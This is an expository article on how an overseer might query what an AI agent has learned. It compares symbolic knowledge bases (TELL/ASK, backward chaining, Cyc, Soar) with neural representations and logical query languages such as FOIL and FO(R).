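# Querying what a learned agent knows: symbolic knowledge bases and neural representations

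## What it means to query an agent's knowledge

To query an agent's knowledge is to ask a computer system a precisely worded question about what it has learned and get back whatever answer its stored information supports. An agent is any system that takes in information and acts on it. Some programs store their knowledge as explicit statements in a formal language, in a collection called a knowledge base, and these have been able to answer such questions for decades. Most of today's AI systems are instead neural networks, which learn from examples or by trial and error and store what they learn as a very large number of numerical settings that nobody wrote or can simply read. Researchers disagree about how an overseer could query such a system, and some doubt that it contains anything that could be queried.

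*Thoughts on Retrieving Knowledge from Neural Networks* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), illustrates the difficulty with a small example. An agent learns to play Minetest, an open-source game set in a world of blocks, by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things out and a numerical reward for success gradually shapes its behaviour. Players mine stone with pickaxes, which are tools and follow the game's rules for tools. For instance, a player cannot stack several of them in one inventory slot. An overseer asks when in training the agent learns that a pickaxe is a tool.

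We can't say whether an agent has learned that something is a tool until we define "tool" and decide what would count as having learned it. In a game, the source code can settle what the words mean. If the code defines a class called Tool, with Pickaxe as a subclass, then "a pickaxe is a tool" can mean that Pickaxe implements all the relevant aspects of Tool. The real world has no source code, so someone who asks when a system learned that Maputo is the capital of Mozambique has to supply the definitions, and may supply bad ones.

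### Stored, implied, stated and acted on

Even once the terms are defined, "has the agent learned it?" can mean several things. The agent may store the fact, meaning that training has left something in the agent that encodes it. Other facts the agent stores may imply it. For example, an agent that has stored that pickaxes are tools and that tools do not stack has enough to conclude that pickaxes do not stack, even if it never draws that conclusion. The agent may state the fact, if it is able to make statements. The Minetest agent only outputs moves, but a language model playing the same game could tell the overseer what a pickaxe is. Or the agent may act on the fact, by never trying to stack its pickaxes.

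An agent may believe more than it stores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a person who believes that there are eight planets. It seems natural to say that this person also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but nobody could store a separate record of each. Philosophers therefore distinguish explicit belief, where the mind holds a representation with that content, from implicit belief, where it does not. On one common account, implicit beliefs are those that a person could swiftly derive from explicit ones.

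The same entry describes a chess program that acts as if it followed a rule it does not store. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, which lead it to almost always try to get its queen out early. No line of the program states this rule, and the rule can't be quickly derived from any line. An observer who inferred from the program's play that it stores the rule would predict its behavior correctly but be wrong about what the program contains.

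People's words and actions can diverge, too. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts in ways that seem inconsistent with that view. On his account, the person's momentary judgment differs from their standing belief, so we can't determine what they believe from their words or their conduct alone.

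An agent's behavior is also hard to sample thoroughly. The overseer in Minetest could run a set of tests and find that the agent never tries to stack iron pickaxes, but the agent might still try to stack bronze ones if it found any. The 2019 post makes this point against testing in general, since nobody can be sure that a list of tests covers every relevant aspect of being a tool.

Whether the overseer should look beyond the agent's behaviour depends on an old dispute about belief. Representationalists think that believing something means, in the central cases, having an internal representation of it that plays the right role in reasoning and action. Dispositionalists think belief is a matter of actual and potential behaviour, and that the internal machinery is incidental. For a strict dispositionalist, a complete enough record of what the agent would do would answer the pickaxe question,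 and nothing found inside the network could overturn that answer. Most people who want to query networks lean toward representationalism, at least in practice, because nobody ever has such a record.

### Propositions, queries and entailment

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The word "pickaxe" doesn't express a proposition, which matters when a researcher finds something in a network that responds to pickaxes.

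A query is a question in a defined form, with a standard fixed in advance for what counts as a correct answer. It can check whether the stored statements support a given proposition, or retrieve every item that fits a description, such as all tools. Both kinds of query need an ontology, which is a vocabulary of kinds, properties and relations for expressing both the question and the knowledge. In the Minetest case, the classes in the source code serve as the ontology. In other cases, someone has to design it, and users can't query any aspect of the subject that the designer left out.

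Some statements entail another if it is true in every situation in which they are all true. Take a store of three:

1. Maputo is the capital of Mozambique.
2. If one place is the capital of another, it lies in that other place.
3. Whatever lies in Mozambique lies in Africa.

Statements 1 and 2 entail that Maputo lies in Mozambique. Together with statement 3, they entail that Maputo lies in Africa, which is not one of the three statements. We can test such an entailment by looking for a counterexample. Here that would be a situation in which all three statements hold but Maputo is outside Africa, and none exists. The store does not entail "Maputo is the largest city in Mozambique", although it is true, because all three statements could hold in a Mozambique with a larger city. The store can also entail something false. If statement 1 had "Portugal" in place of "Mozambique", it would follow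 logically that Maputo lies in Portugal.

Logicians write Cn(X) for the set of all consequences of a set of statements X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives two conditions that go back to the logician Alfred Tarski:

- X ⊆ Cn(X): the consequences of a set include the set itself.
- Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X): drawing the consequences of the consequences yields nothing new.

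Cn(X) is the deductive closure of X. (Some philosophers reject the second condition for natural languages, where a chain of inferences through vague words can lead to an absurd conclusion.) Even for the three statements above, the closure is infinite, because "Maputo lies in Africa" entails "Maputo lies in Africa or Lisbon does", and any other sentence could follow the "or".

The standard mathematical treatment of belief before the 1980s implied that a believer believes everything that follows from their beliefs, although no finite reasoner works through all of those consequences. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, thought this a poor basis for AI systems with knowledge bases and proposed a logic that separates implicit beliefs, which are closed under consequence, from explicit beliefs, which need not be. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) illustrate the difference with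 an everyday example. Most people who can correctly say whether 97 is a prime number have to think about it first, and the longer they take, the more inclined they are to say that they worked it out rather than that they knew it all along.

### Weights and activations

A neural network contains no sentences, so it is not obvious what would play the part of X. EleutherAI, a research group, trained a real agent in Minetest on a humbler task than mining, namely breaking wood, and its network is small enough to describe. The input consists of recent frames from the game, reduced in size and stripped of colour, so that each is a grid of brightness values. These numbers pass through three layers of simple calculating units. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a number of its own, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. For a unit with two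 inputs:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −4, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 = 2, and the unit passes on 2. The inputs 1 and 1 give −2, and the unit passes on 0. Real units have many more inputs and usually add a constant. After the last layer, the network outputs probabilities for the agent's possible moves and an estimate of how promising the situation is.

The multipliers w are the weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them to make rewarded moves more likely, and they stay fixed once training stops. The outputs of the units are the activations. Each new frame produces new activations, computed with the same weights.

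This procedure doesn't assign each fact to a particular place. In a distributed representation, each item involves many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. For example, a pickaxe in view might excite units 1, 2 and 4, a shovel units 1, 3 and 4, and a lump of stone units 2 and 3. The whole pattern identifies the pickaxe, but no single unit does. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it makes the patterns even harder to separate.

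Real networks are sometimes tidier than the toy example. EleutherAI's researchers studied a network whose only task was to walk up to trees and hit them. They found one unit in the second layer and one in the third that responded fairly consistently to trees, and they confirmed that the third-layer unit influenced which way the agent turned. The agent still steered correctly in night scenes, where trees are brighter than their surroundings, so it was not merely following dark patches. But a large group of second-layer units matched nothing the researchers could recognise in the images, and they concluded that they did not fully understand the network.

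Finding a tree detector is also not enough to answer a query. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes finding concepts in a network from finding propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a belief, a goal, or a supposition. An agent that represents "there is a pickaxe in the inventory" might believe it has one or might want one.

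Chalmers also applies a distinction that philosophers draw for people to neural networks. A dispositional belief is one that a person holds even when it isn't active. For example, someone fast asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent belief is currently active, and Chalmers suggests "judgment" as a better name for it. In a neural network, he says, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones. He does not want this to depend on whether AI systems have minds, and he allows less demanding notions, such as a system's "model" of the world, in place of belief.

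While the Minetest agent is looking at a tree, its activations may contain no information about pickaxes, even if its weights encode a lot about them. Finding nothing about pickaxes in the activations at that moment is not evidence that the agent lacks this knowledge, so the overseer has to find an input that activates it. But the agent can tell whether there is a pickaxe in its inventory right now only from its current input, so the overseer can't learn this from the weights alone.

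Some philosophers also use "dispositional" for beliefs that are merely implied, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against mixing the two uses. A fact can be fully stored in the weights while inactive, whereas a consequence of that fact may have nothing in the weights corresponding to it.

### What an overseer would want from an answer

An answer should accurately report what the agent has learned, even if the agent is wrong about the world. If an agent has learned that Maputo is the capital of Portugal, a query about Portugal's capital should return Maputo. A method of inquiry can go wrong by supplying the right answer from its own resources, or from the overseer's expectations, and attributing it to the agent. This risk is greatest with latent knowledge, which concerns matters that the overseer cannot check directly.

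The answer should also be complete. In *Challenge*, DanielFilan (2021) set the goal of knowing literally everything that the best go-playing program knows about go. Success would include being able to predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without running it, and to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the original's numerical parameters. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that on some meanings of "know" the goal was wildly unmanageable, like trying to turn an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of propositions. DanielFilan replied that the propositions could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y", but granted that it was not obvious to him that the target was realistic. Another commenter, Nisan, proposed a weaker reading in which a question-answering system explains any move, position or principle on request, so nobody has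 to hold all of the program's knowledge at once.

The weaker reading looks like the only workable one. Chalmers makes a similar point with the "or" sentences. If a system that believes p also believes "p or q" for every q, a full log of its beliefs would never end. One remedy he suggests is a search or query process that returns the attitudes meeting a given criterion. But answering only on request has a drawback, which the 2019 post identified. If nobody thinks to ask the crucial question, the knowledge stays in the system, even though the system has concealed nothing. An exhaustive readout would not necessarily help. The post imagines a network that has learned general relativity in a world whose physicists have not discovered it and whose mathematicians lack the tools to formulate it, so they could not understand even a perfect extraction of what the network knows.

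Finally, the answer should cover consequences that the system has never stated and perhaps never drawn. An agent that holds the premises today may combine them tomorrow, and the overseer would like to know beforehand. Which consequences to include is partly a matter of choice. Including only those the agent can derive quickly is a modest standard, but a vague one, since quickness comes in degrees. The full deductive closure is precisely defined, but it includes conclusions that no machine will ever reach. It also excludes everything that is only probable. For example, if every swan so far has been white, the next one is likely to be white, but this does not follow deductively. Much of what a network learns from experience is presumably of this kind.

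There are six main views on how to query an agent's knowledge, or on why it can't be done. One is that the knowledge should be stored in an explicit knowledge base, where a separate reasoning program can derive whatever follows from it. Another is to leave the network as it is and ask formally defined queries about the function it computes. If the system can use language, an overseer can ask it questions and treat its replies as evidence of what it knows. Some researchers instead train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from the network's activations. Others train activation decoders, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words or answer questions about them. Finally, some researchers hold that a network contains no separate propositions, so there is no single one to query.

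## The case for explicit knowledge bases

Supporters of explicit knowledge bases would deal with the overseer's problem when they design the agent, by giving it a knowledge base to reason from. A question about what the agent knows then becomes a question about what the statements in the knowledge base entail, which has a definite answer.

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, illustrate the idea of a knowledge base with two tiny programs that print the colours of things. In one, each colour sits inside its own printing instruction, so the input "snow" makes the program print "It's white." The other has one general printing instruction and a separate list of facts: snow is white, grass is green, the sky is yellow. Both programs print the same words, including the mistake about the sky, but only the second has a knowledge base.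 Levesque and Brachman set two conditions for calling a system knowledge-based, drawing on a hypothesis from the philosopher Brian Smith. An observer must be able to read the system's stored structures as propositions, and those structures must cause the behaviour expected of a system that believed them. A programmer's comment in the code might meet the first condition, but it fails the second because deleting it doesn't affect what the program does.

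### TELL and ASK

Levesque (1984), in *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation*, defined a knowledge base by what people can tell it and ask it, and left open what data structures it uses. TELL adds a statement. ASK takes a question and returns the answer that the statements support. If KB is the set of statements, ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not", then the answer to a yes-or-no question α is:

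- yes, if KB ⊨ α
- no, if KB ⊨ ¬α
- unknown, if neither holds

Levesque wrote the statements in first-order logic, a formal language with names, properties and relations, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "every" and "some". He extended the language so that users could also ask about the base's own knowledge. Suppose a user has told the base only that one of the chests in a game contains a pickaxe. The answer to "Does some chest contain a pickaxe?" is yes, but the answer to "Is there a chest that you know to contain a pickaxe?" is no. An overseer needs questions of the second kind to find the limits of an agent's knowledge.

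Users can TELL the base such sentences too, and Levesque's main technical result was that the base can still store the outcome using only ordinary first-order statements. For example, if the base has information about exactly two pickaxes, it can store "there is a pickaxe you don't know about" as "there is a pickaxe other than these two".

### A query worked through

Take a base for the Minetest agent, with one fact and two rules. The name *bronze* stands for the bronze pickaxe, and the arrow means "if":

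1. pickaxe(bronze)
2. tool(x) ← pickaxe(x)
3. unstackable(x) ← tool(x)

The knowledge base records that the bronze pickaxe is a pickaxe, every pickaxe is a tool, and every tool is unstackable. The overseer asks whether the bronze pickaxe is unstackable. No statement in the base addresses this directly.

To apply a general rule to a particular item, the reasoning program uses unification, which looks for values of the variables that make two expressions identical. For example, unstackable(x) and unstackable(bronze) unify when x = bronze. The expressions tool(x) and unstackable(bronze) do not unify because the properties differ, and heavier(x, x) and heavier(iron, bronze) do not unify because x cannot stand for both iron and bronze.

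In backward chaining, the program starts from the question and works back towards the facts:

- The goal is unstackable(bronze). It matches no fact, but it unifies with the left side of rule 3 when x = bronze. The rule's right side becomes the new goal, tool(bronze).
- The goal tool(bronze) unifies with the left side of rule 2, again with x = bronze. The new goal is pickaxe(bronze).
- The goal pickaxe(bronze) is statement 1. No goals remain, so the answer is yes.

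The same steps in reverse order form a proof. The bronze pickaxe is a pickaxe (statement 1), so it is a tool (rule 2), so it is unstackable (rule 3). The overseer receives this proof with the answer and can check each step by simple matching, without trusting the program that found it. If the answer is wrong, one of the three statements must be wrong, and the overseer can correct it. The overseer can also leave a blank in the question. Given the query unstackable(y), the program returns every item it can show is unstackable, which here is just y = bronze.

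Earlier, an overseer who had tested the agent with iron pickaxes could not rule out that it would try to stack bronze ones. Rule 2 covers every pickaxe, so the overseer can now rule this out without further tests, as long as the agent actually chooses its moves by consulting the knowledge base.

Forward chaining instead starts from the facts. The program applies every rule that fits, adds the results to the base, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here it would add tool(bronze) and then unstackable(bronze), so the program could answer the overseer's question by looking it up. But the program also derives statements nobody asks about, so a base with a thousand pickaxes would acquire two thousand extra statements. Backward chaining does only the work a question requires, but it may repeat that work for the next question, and a simple version can run forever on circular rules such as "x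 is next to y if y is next to x".

### When the base holds only "A or B"

Suppose the knowledge base contains only the statement "the chest holds a pickaxe or a shovel." The chest could then hold only a pickaxe, only a shovel, or both. The base entails neither "the chest holds a pickaxe" nor its negation, so the answer to "Does the chest hold a pickaxe?" is unknown.

If the overseer asks for a list of what is in the chest, the usual standard is to return the certain answers, which are the items that are in the chest in every situation compatible with the base. The pickaxe is missing from one of the three situations and the shovel from another, so the list is empty. Yet the answer to "is there anything in the chest?" is yes. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a similar example in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. Three blocks form a stack. The top one is green, the bottom one is not,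 and the middle one's color is unknown. Some green block must be directly on top of a block that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it sits on the bottom one, and if it isn't, the top one sits on it. The program can prove this by taking the two cases separately, but it can't name the pair of blocks.

All of this relies on the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the knowledge base does not entail may still be true. Ordinary databases usually use the closed-world assumption, under which such a statement is false. Levesque and Brachman describe a university database that lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. A query for the number of courses the department offers returns 2. The listed facts alone do not entail that answer, because the two codes could name the same course and other courses could be missing from the list. The answer follows only if we also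 assume that different names refer to different things and that the list is complete.

The closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction when a base contains "A or B" but entails neither A nor B. Because neither is entailed, both are assumed false, which contradicts "A or B". The assumption is always consistent for bases like the pickaxe one, where every statement is a plain fact or a rule with a single positive conclusion.

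Prolog, a programming language based on backward chaining, uses a procedural relative of this assumption called negation as failure, which treats "not P" as established once every way of proving P has been tried and has failed. This is convenient for rules such as "enter the cave if there is no lava in it", but it lets new information overturn an old conclusion, which never happens with entailment. An overseer also can't tell from a closed-world system's "no" alone whether the agent has learned that the cave contains no lava or has never learned anything about the cave.

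Another way to deal with incomplete knowledge is to keep it out of the base. In *Vivid Knowledge and Tractable Reasoning*, Etherington, Borgida and colleagues propose converting what a system is told into a vivid knowledge base, in which each symbol corresponds to one thing in the world and plain facts record how those things are related. "Dan drank 7 ounces of gin" and "Jack drank 6 ounces" are vivid. "Together they drank 13 ounces, and Dan had one more than Jack" contains the same information but is not vivid, because finding how much each man drank takes a calculation. With a vivid base, a system can answer simple questions by look-up.

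The conversion can lose information, though. Given the statement that Joe is a teacher or a professor, the system might store only that he is an instructor, a category that covers both. Under the closed-world assumption, it would then conclude that Joe is neither a teacher nor a professor, which contradicts the original statement. Etherington and colleagues avoid this with a weaker assumption that leaves such alternatives open, and they keep the original statements for questions that the vivid base can't answer.

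### What exact answers cost

A reasoning program is sound if every conclusion it returns is entailed by the knowledge base, and complete if it can return every entailed conclusion. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that returns nothing is sound and one that returns every possible conclusion is complete. An overseer needs both to get everything that an agent's knowledge supports and nothing else.

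For full first-order logic, no program can be sound and complete and also be sure of finishing. If the base entails a statement, a complete prover will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the prover may run forever, and the user can't tell whether a proof is still coming. A mathematician with an open problem might be willing to wait months, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining can't. Levesque and Brachman consider imposing a time limit and answering "unknown" when it runs out. They reject this solution because the answer then depends on the speed and tactics of a particular program as well as on what the statements mean.

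The trouble comes from incomplete knowledge. Levesque and Brachman observe that a language like first-order logic gets its power more from what it lets us leave unsaid than from what it lets us say. We can say that Sue's parent is Bill or George without saying which, or that Bill has a male cousin without naming him. A program may then have to consider every way of filling the gaps. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out that n statements of the form "this or that" produce 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion when n = 30.

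Designers can avoid this by restricting the language, but it is hard to guess which restrictions matter. Levesque and Brachman compare two small languages for describing categories, such as "person whose every friend is a doctor", by how hard it is to decide from the wording alone whether one description is more general than another. Doyle and Patil note that this task is essentially equivalent to logical entailment, so it is a fair test of reasoning in general. In the smaller language, an algorithm can do it in time that grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. The larger language adds only the ability to restrict a relation, as in "every *male* friend is a doctor", and the task becomes at least as hard as problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient algorithm.

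The added feature makes inference so much harder because it reintroduces reasoning by cases. Suppose a person's friends with children are all rich, and so are the friends whose children, if any, are all doctors. All of this person's friends must then be rich, because a friend with no children trivially meets the second condition. Neither half of the description establishes this alone, so a program can't rely on comparing descriptions piece by piece. In an earlier paper on the same result, *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) called the difficulty of inference "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language.

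Later work has studied this trade-off in detail. The pickaxe knowledge base is written in Datalog, a language of facts and rules about named things. Description logics, which are languages for defining categories and the relations between them, underlie OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web.

| Language | Worst-case cost of answering a query |
|---|---|
| Datalog, with the rules fixed | Polynomial in the number of facts |
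| Datalog, with the rules allowed to grow | Exponential |
| EL, a small description logic used for large medical vocabularies | Polynomial |
| Propositional logic ("and", "or" and "not", without quantifiers) | Exponential for every known method |
| ALC, a description logic with "or" and "not" | Exponential |
| SROIQ, the description logic behind the full version of OWL 2 | At least doubly exponential |
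| Full first-order logic | No procedure is certain to finish |

These are worst cases, and many questions put to an expressive base are easy. Levesque and Brachman reply that nobody knows how to characterise an average case, so a system that other software depends on can't promise good behaviour on that basis. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* offers a compromise. It separates the two main uses of "or" in a knowledge base, expressing rules and expressing ignorance about particular things. For such bases, it defines a limited form of belief that a program can compute efficiently in the propositional case and in finite time in the first-order case. The overseer loses some entailments but still has a precise account of which answers to expect.

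### Cyc

The largest attempt to put this view into practice is Cyc, a knowledge base of common sense that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have. The first is explanation, meaning that a user who keeps asking "why?" should get increasingly basic reasons, ending in statements whose source is on record. Lenat and Marcus argue that Cyc can provide this because it keeps a complete trace of each argument, and that language models can't.

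In one of their examples, the program must determine whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It combines "a daughter is one's child" with "people love their children" to get "people love their daughters", and applies this to the person. Other rules state that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. After about half a dozen more steps, the program derives that the person is smiling, which contradicts its assumption.

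But people don't always love their children, and like most of Cyc's rules, this one holds only by default. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument, not a proof. Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer, then uses further rules to choose between them. For example, if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc answers Basque because the argument based on his city is more specific. This departs somewhat from the clean definition of ASK, since the correct answer now depends on the rules for weighing arguments as well as on what the statements entail. An overseer can still read both the rules and the statements.

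Cyc also shows how completeness can be lost at scale. Its designers refused to restrict the language because they wanted to express sentences such as "Putin wants the U.S. to be worried that…". Instead, they added more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each fast on one type of problem. One handles relations that form chains, such as location. It works out in advance which places are inside which others, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The last resort was a general theorem prover. In a footnote, Lenat admits that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that his team had quietly turned it off about ten years earlier. So if Cyc returns no answer, an overseer can't conclude that its statements don't support one.

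The usual objection to Cyc is how much labor it took to build. Lenat and Marcus put the knowledge base at tens of millions of hand-written statements and the work at 2,000 person-years over four decades. These figures come from Lenat, who founded Cyc, but the paper's account of the method makes them believable. Staff would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", notice that readers know the head is the horse's, and write down what those readers must know, which is that horses have heads and barns don't. Then they would look for the most general version that was still true by default, and add that an animal has only one head, which it keeps for life.

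Lenat and Marcus reply that general rules make up for the effort. It would take around a hundred million rules to state separately that each pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing has no members in common. Cyc's staff instead connected the knowledge base to the Linnaean classification of species and wrote one rule: assume that two groups don't overlap unless one falls under the other. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat also argued that machine learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. He said that mastering chess or Go was very different from holding long conversations that lead people to decisions involving human life. Language models now hold such conversations without a hand-written knowledge base, but Lenat and Marcus's case for explicit statements is stronger when the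 question is whether anyone can audit the advice these models give.

Few people outside Lenat's company followed his lead. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception as lukewarm, suggests this may be partly because Cyc is a closed system, and proposes a simpler reasoner called s(CASP), which also works backwards from a goal. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic* (2023), Wolfram wrote that he had never managed to use Cyc himself. He admired it as an experiment but thought it had mainly shown the need for frameworks that go beyond logic.

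### Agents that learn statements

Cyc's builders wrote its statements by hand, but an agent can also learn statements. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, is a general design for agents that keep their long-term knowledge as if-then rules. When its rules don't determine what to do next, a Soar agent sets a subgoal to decide and reasons until it reaches a result. In a process called chunking, it then traces which features of the situation the result depended on, replaces the particular items with variables, and stores a new rule.

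Suppose a Soar agent in Minetest is holding two pickaxes and has no rule about whether to put them in one slot. It works out that pickaxes are tools, that tools are unstackable, and that the move would fail. Chunking might then produce the rule "if the move is to stack x, and x is a pickaxe, reject it". From then on, the agent rejects such moves without repeating this reasoning. In this example, chunking has only made explicit what the agent's earlier rules already implied, so it can't by itself explain where the knowledge about tools came from.

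Inductive logic programming can supply new general rules. The learning program receives background knowledge B, a set of positive examples and a set of negative ones, all written as logical statements. It searches for a set of rules H such that:

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example e
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example e

The background and the new rules together must entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose the background states that the iron pickaxe and the wooden shovel are tools and that stone and dirt are blocks, and the agent has found that these tools don't stack and these blocks do. The rule unstackable(x) ← tool(x) meets both conditions. A list of the two unstackable items does too, so learning programs generally prefer shorter or more general hypotheses to avoid such lists. The learned rule goes beyond the evidence and could be false, but it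 is available to queries as soon as the program adds it. Such an agent learned that a pickaxe is a tool at the exact moment when its statements first entailed that fact.

The difficulty is supplying the background knowledge. Someone has to choose the vocabulary, here *tool* and *block*, and something has to identify the object in view as a tool. Some programs can invent new properties, but this makes an already large search much larger. The real Minetest agent received grids of brightness values, which contain no statements of the form tool(x).

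### Brittleness and meaning

Critics often call symbolic systems brittle, meaning that they work well on cases their designers foresaw and fail abruptly on others. A missing rule can make an easy question unanswerable. A contradiction is worse, because in classical logic contradictory statements entail everything. A knowledge base containing statements that the bronze pickaxe is stackable and that it is not would also entail that Maputo is in Portugal. Cyc limits the damage by treating most rules as defaults and by dividing its knowledge into about 10,000 named contexts. For example, Jedi exist in its *Star Wars* context but not in its real-world one.

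Reasoning from defaults becomes less reliable as the chain of steps gets longer. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were 99% reliable and errors were independent, an argument of that length would hold only about 37% of the time. They acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors, and suggest using a language model to check them. They also apply the criticism of brittleness to language models. ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. This example dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about current models.

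A deeper objection is that a valid derivation does not show that the symbols match the world. The reasoning program never uses the meaning of the word "tool". If we replaced *pickaxe*, *tool* and *unstackable* with P, Q and R throughout the base, every step of the proof would still be valid. Brachman and Levesque acknowledge that the program has no access to the meanings its users intend. It can't infer "Fido is a mammal" from "Fido is a dog" until someone adds that all dogs are mammals. Entailment guarantees only that if the statements are true on the intended reading, so is the conclusion.

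If a knowledge base contains the statement that the sky is yellow, an overseer can find the mistake by querying the base and correct it by changing that statement. It is harder to detect a symbol that has come to mean something else. Suppose the agent's vision system applies *tool* to anything with a handle, including a bucket that does stack. If the base has a rule that tools don't stack, it would contain a valid proof that the bucket doesn't stack, and the overseer couldn't find the error by reading the proof.

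An overseer also needs to know that the base controls what the agent does. Designers could add a knowledge base to a trained network only for inspection, while the network still chose the agent's actions. Such an agent would fail Smith's second condition. ASK would still return exactly what the statements entail, but the agent might try to stack its pickaxes even if the base entails that pickaxes don't stack.

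## The case for logical queries over the network itself

Some database theorists would query the network that chooses the agent's moves instead of a separate knowledge base. A trained network is finite, so we can store it in an ordinary database as one table of units and another of weighted connections. It also computes a definite function from inputs to outputs. A precise question about the tables or the function therefore has a correct answer, even if it concerns inputs nobody has tested.

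Users would write such questions in a declarative query language, where they specify what they want to know and a program works out how to find it. SQL, the standard language for databases, works this way.

### Queries over yes-or-no features

The simplest case is a model that takes a list of yes-or-no features and returns a yes or a no. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduces a query language for such models called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). The paper's main example is a bank's model for deciding on loans, which uses seven features: whether the applicant has a stable job, is over 40, has had a loan before, owns a house, has children, is married, and has a criminal record.

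A full instance gives every feature the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no). A partial instance leaves some features undefined, written ⊥. FOIL is first-order logic with two relations:

- Pos(x): x is a full instance that the model accepts.
- x ⊆ y: y has the same value as x wherever x has one.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the bank's model would ever accept a married applicant without children. In FOIL, the question is:

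∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x)

In words, there is an accepted applicant whose fifth feature is 0 and whose sixth is 1. The overseer can also ask for the reasons behind a decision. If the model accepts everyone who has a stable job and no criminal record, whatever their other features, those two values are a sufficient reason for accepting any such applicant. To test for one kind of bias, the overseer can ask whether any two applicants differ only in marital status but get different decisions.

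With seven features there are only 128 possible applicants, so a program could check them all, but with 350 there are 2³⁵⁰, which is too many to check. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) notes that the set of instances a FOIL query concerns can be exponentially larger than the model itself. A practical program therefore has to work from the model's structure.

Even that can be hard. Arenas and colleagues studied decision trees, which sort each case through a series of questions and are reputed to be easy to interpret. They found a short query that is NP-hard on these trees. The query is whether a partial application can be filled in so that the model accepts it and no change to a single feature would reverse the decision. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

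Queries that use only "some" or only "every" are easy to answer on decision trees, but they can't express many things, including sufficient reasons. When Arenas and colleagues added the conditions needed to express these, some queries became NP-hard on trees, even though people find trees easy to read. All of the queries stayed easy on perceptrons, which are single units that accept an input if a weighted sum reaches a threshold.

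The easier queries run quickly on trees of ordinary size. Arenas and colleagues ran 60 of them on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features, and none took more than 2.5 seconds on a modest personal computer. Their prototype also handles numbers by dividing them into ranges, using dividing points from both the tree and the query. A tree that tests only whether someone is 16 or under and whether they are 24 or under treats ages 17 and 19 alike, but a query about people aged 18 or under has to separate them.

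### Two ways to query a network

People in machine learning often say that they "query" a neural network when they run it on an input, usually real numbers such as the brightness values in the Minetest agent's frames. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) points out that database users expect much more. Given a table of employees and salaries, they can look up Anne's salary, but they can also count how many people earn less than Anne or check whether any two employees earn the same. The paper compares two languages that would let people query networks with similar flexibility.

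FO(R) is first-order logic over the real numbers, with addition, multiplication, comparison and a symbol F for the function that the network computes. Its variables range over all real numbers, so a single formula can cover infinitely many inputs, but it can't refer to units or weights. One common query concerns robustness, which is whether small changes to an input *a* can cause large changes in the output:

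∀x (d(x, a) < ε → |F(x) − F(a)| < δ)

Here d is a distance between inputs, and the user chooses ε and δ. The formula is true if every input within ε of *a* gives an output within δ of F(a).

Another query finds counterfactual explanations. Suppose a bank's network gives each applicant a score, the bank lends to those who score at least 0.9, and it has turned down an applicant with features *a*. To find the smallest change that would have got this person the loan, we look for an x such that:

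F(x) ≥ 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) ≥ 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

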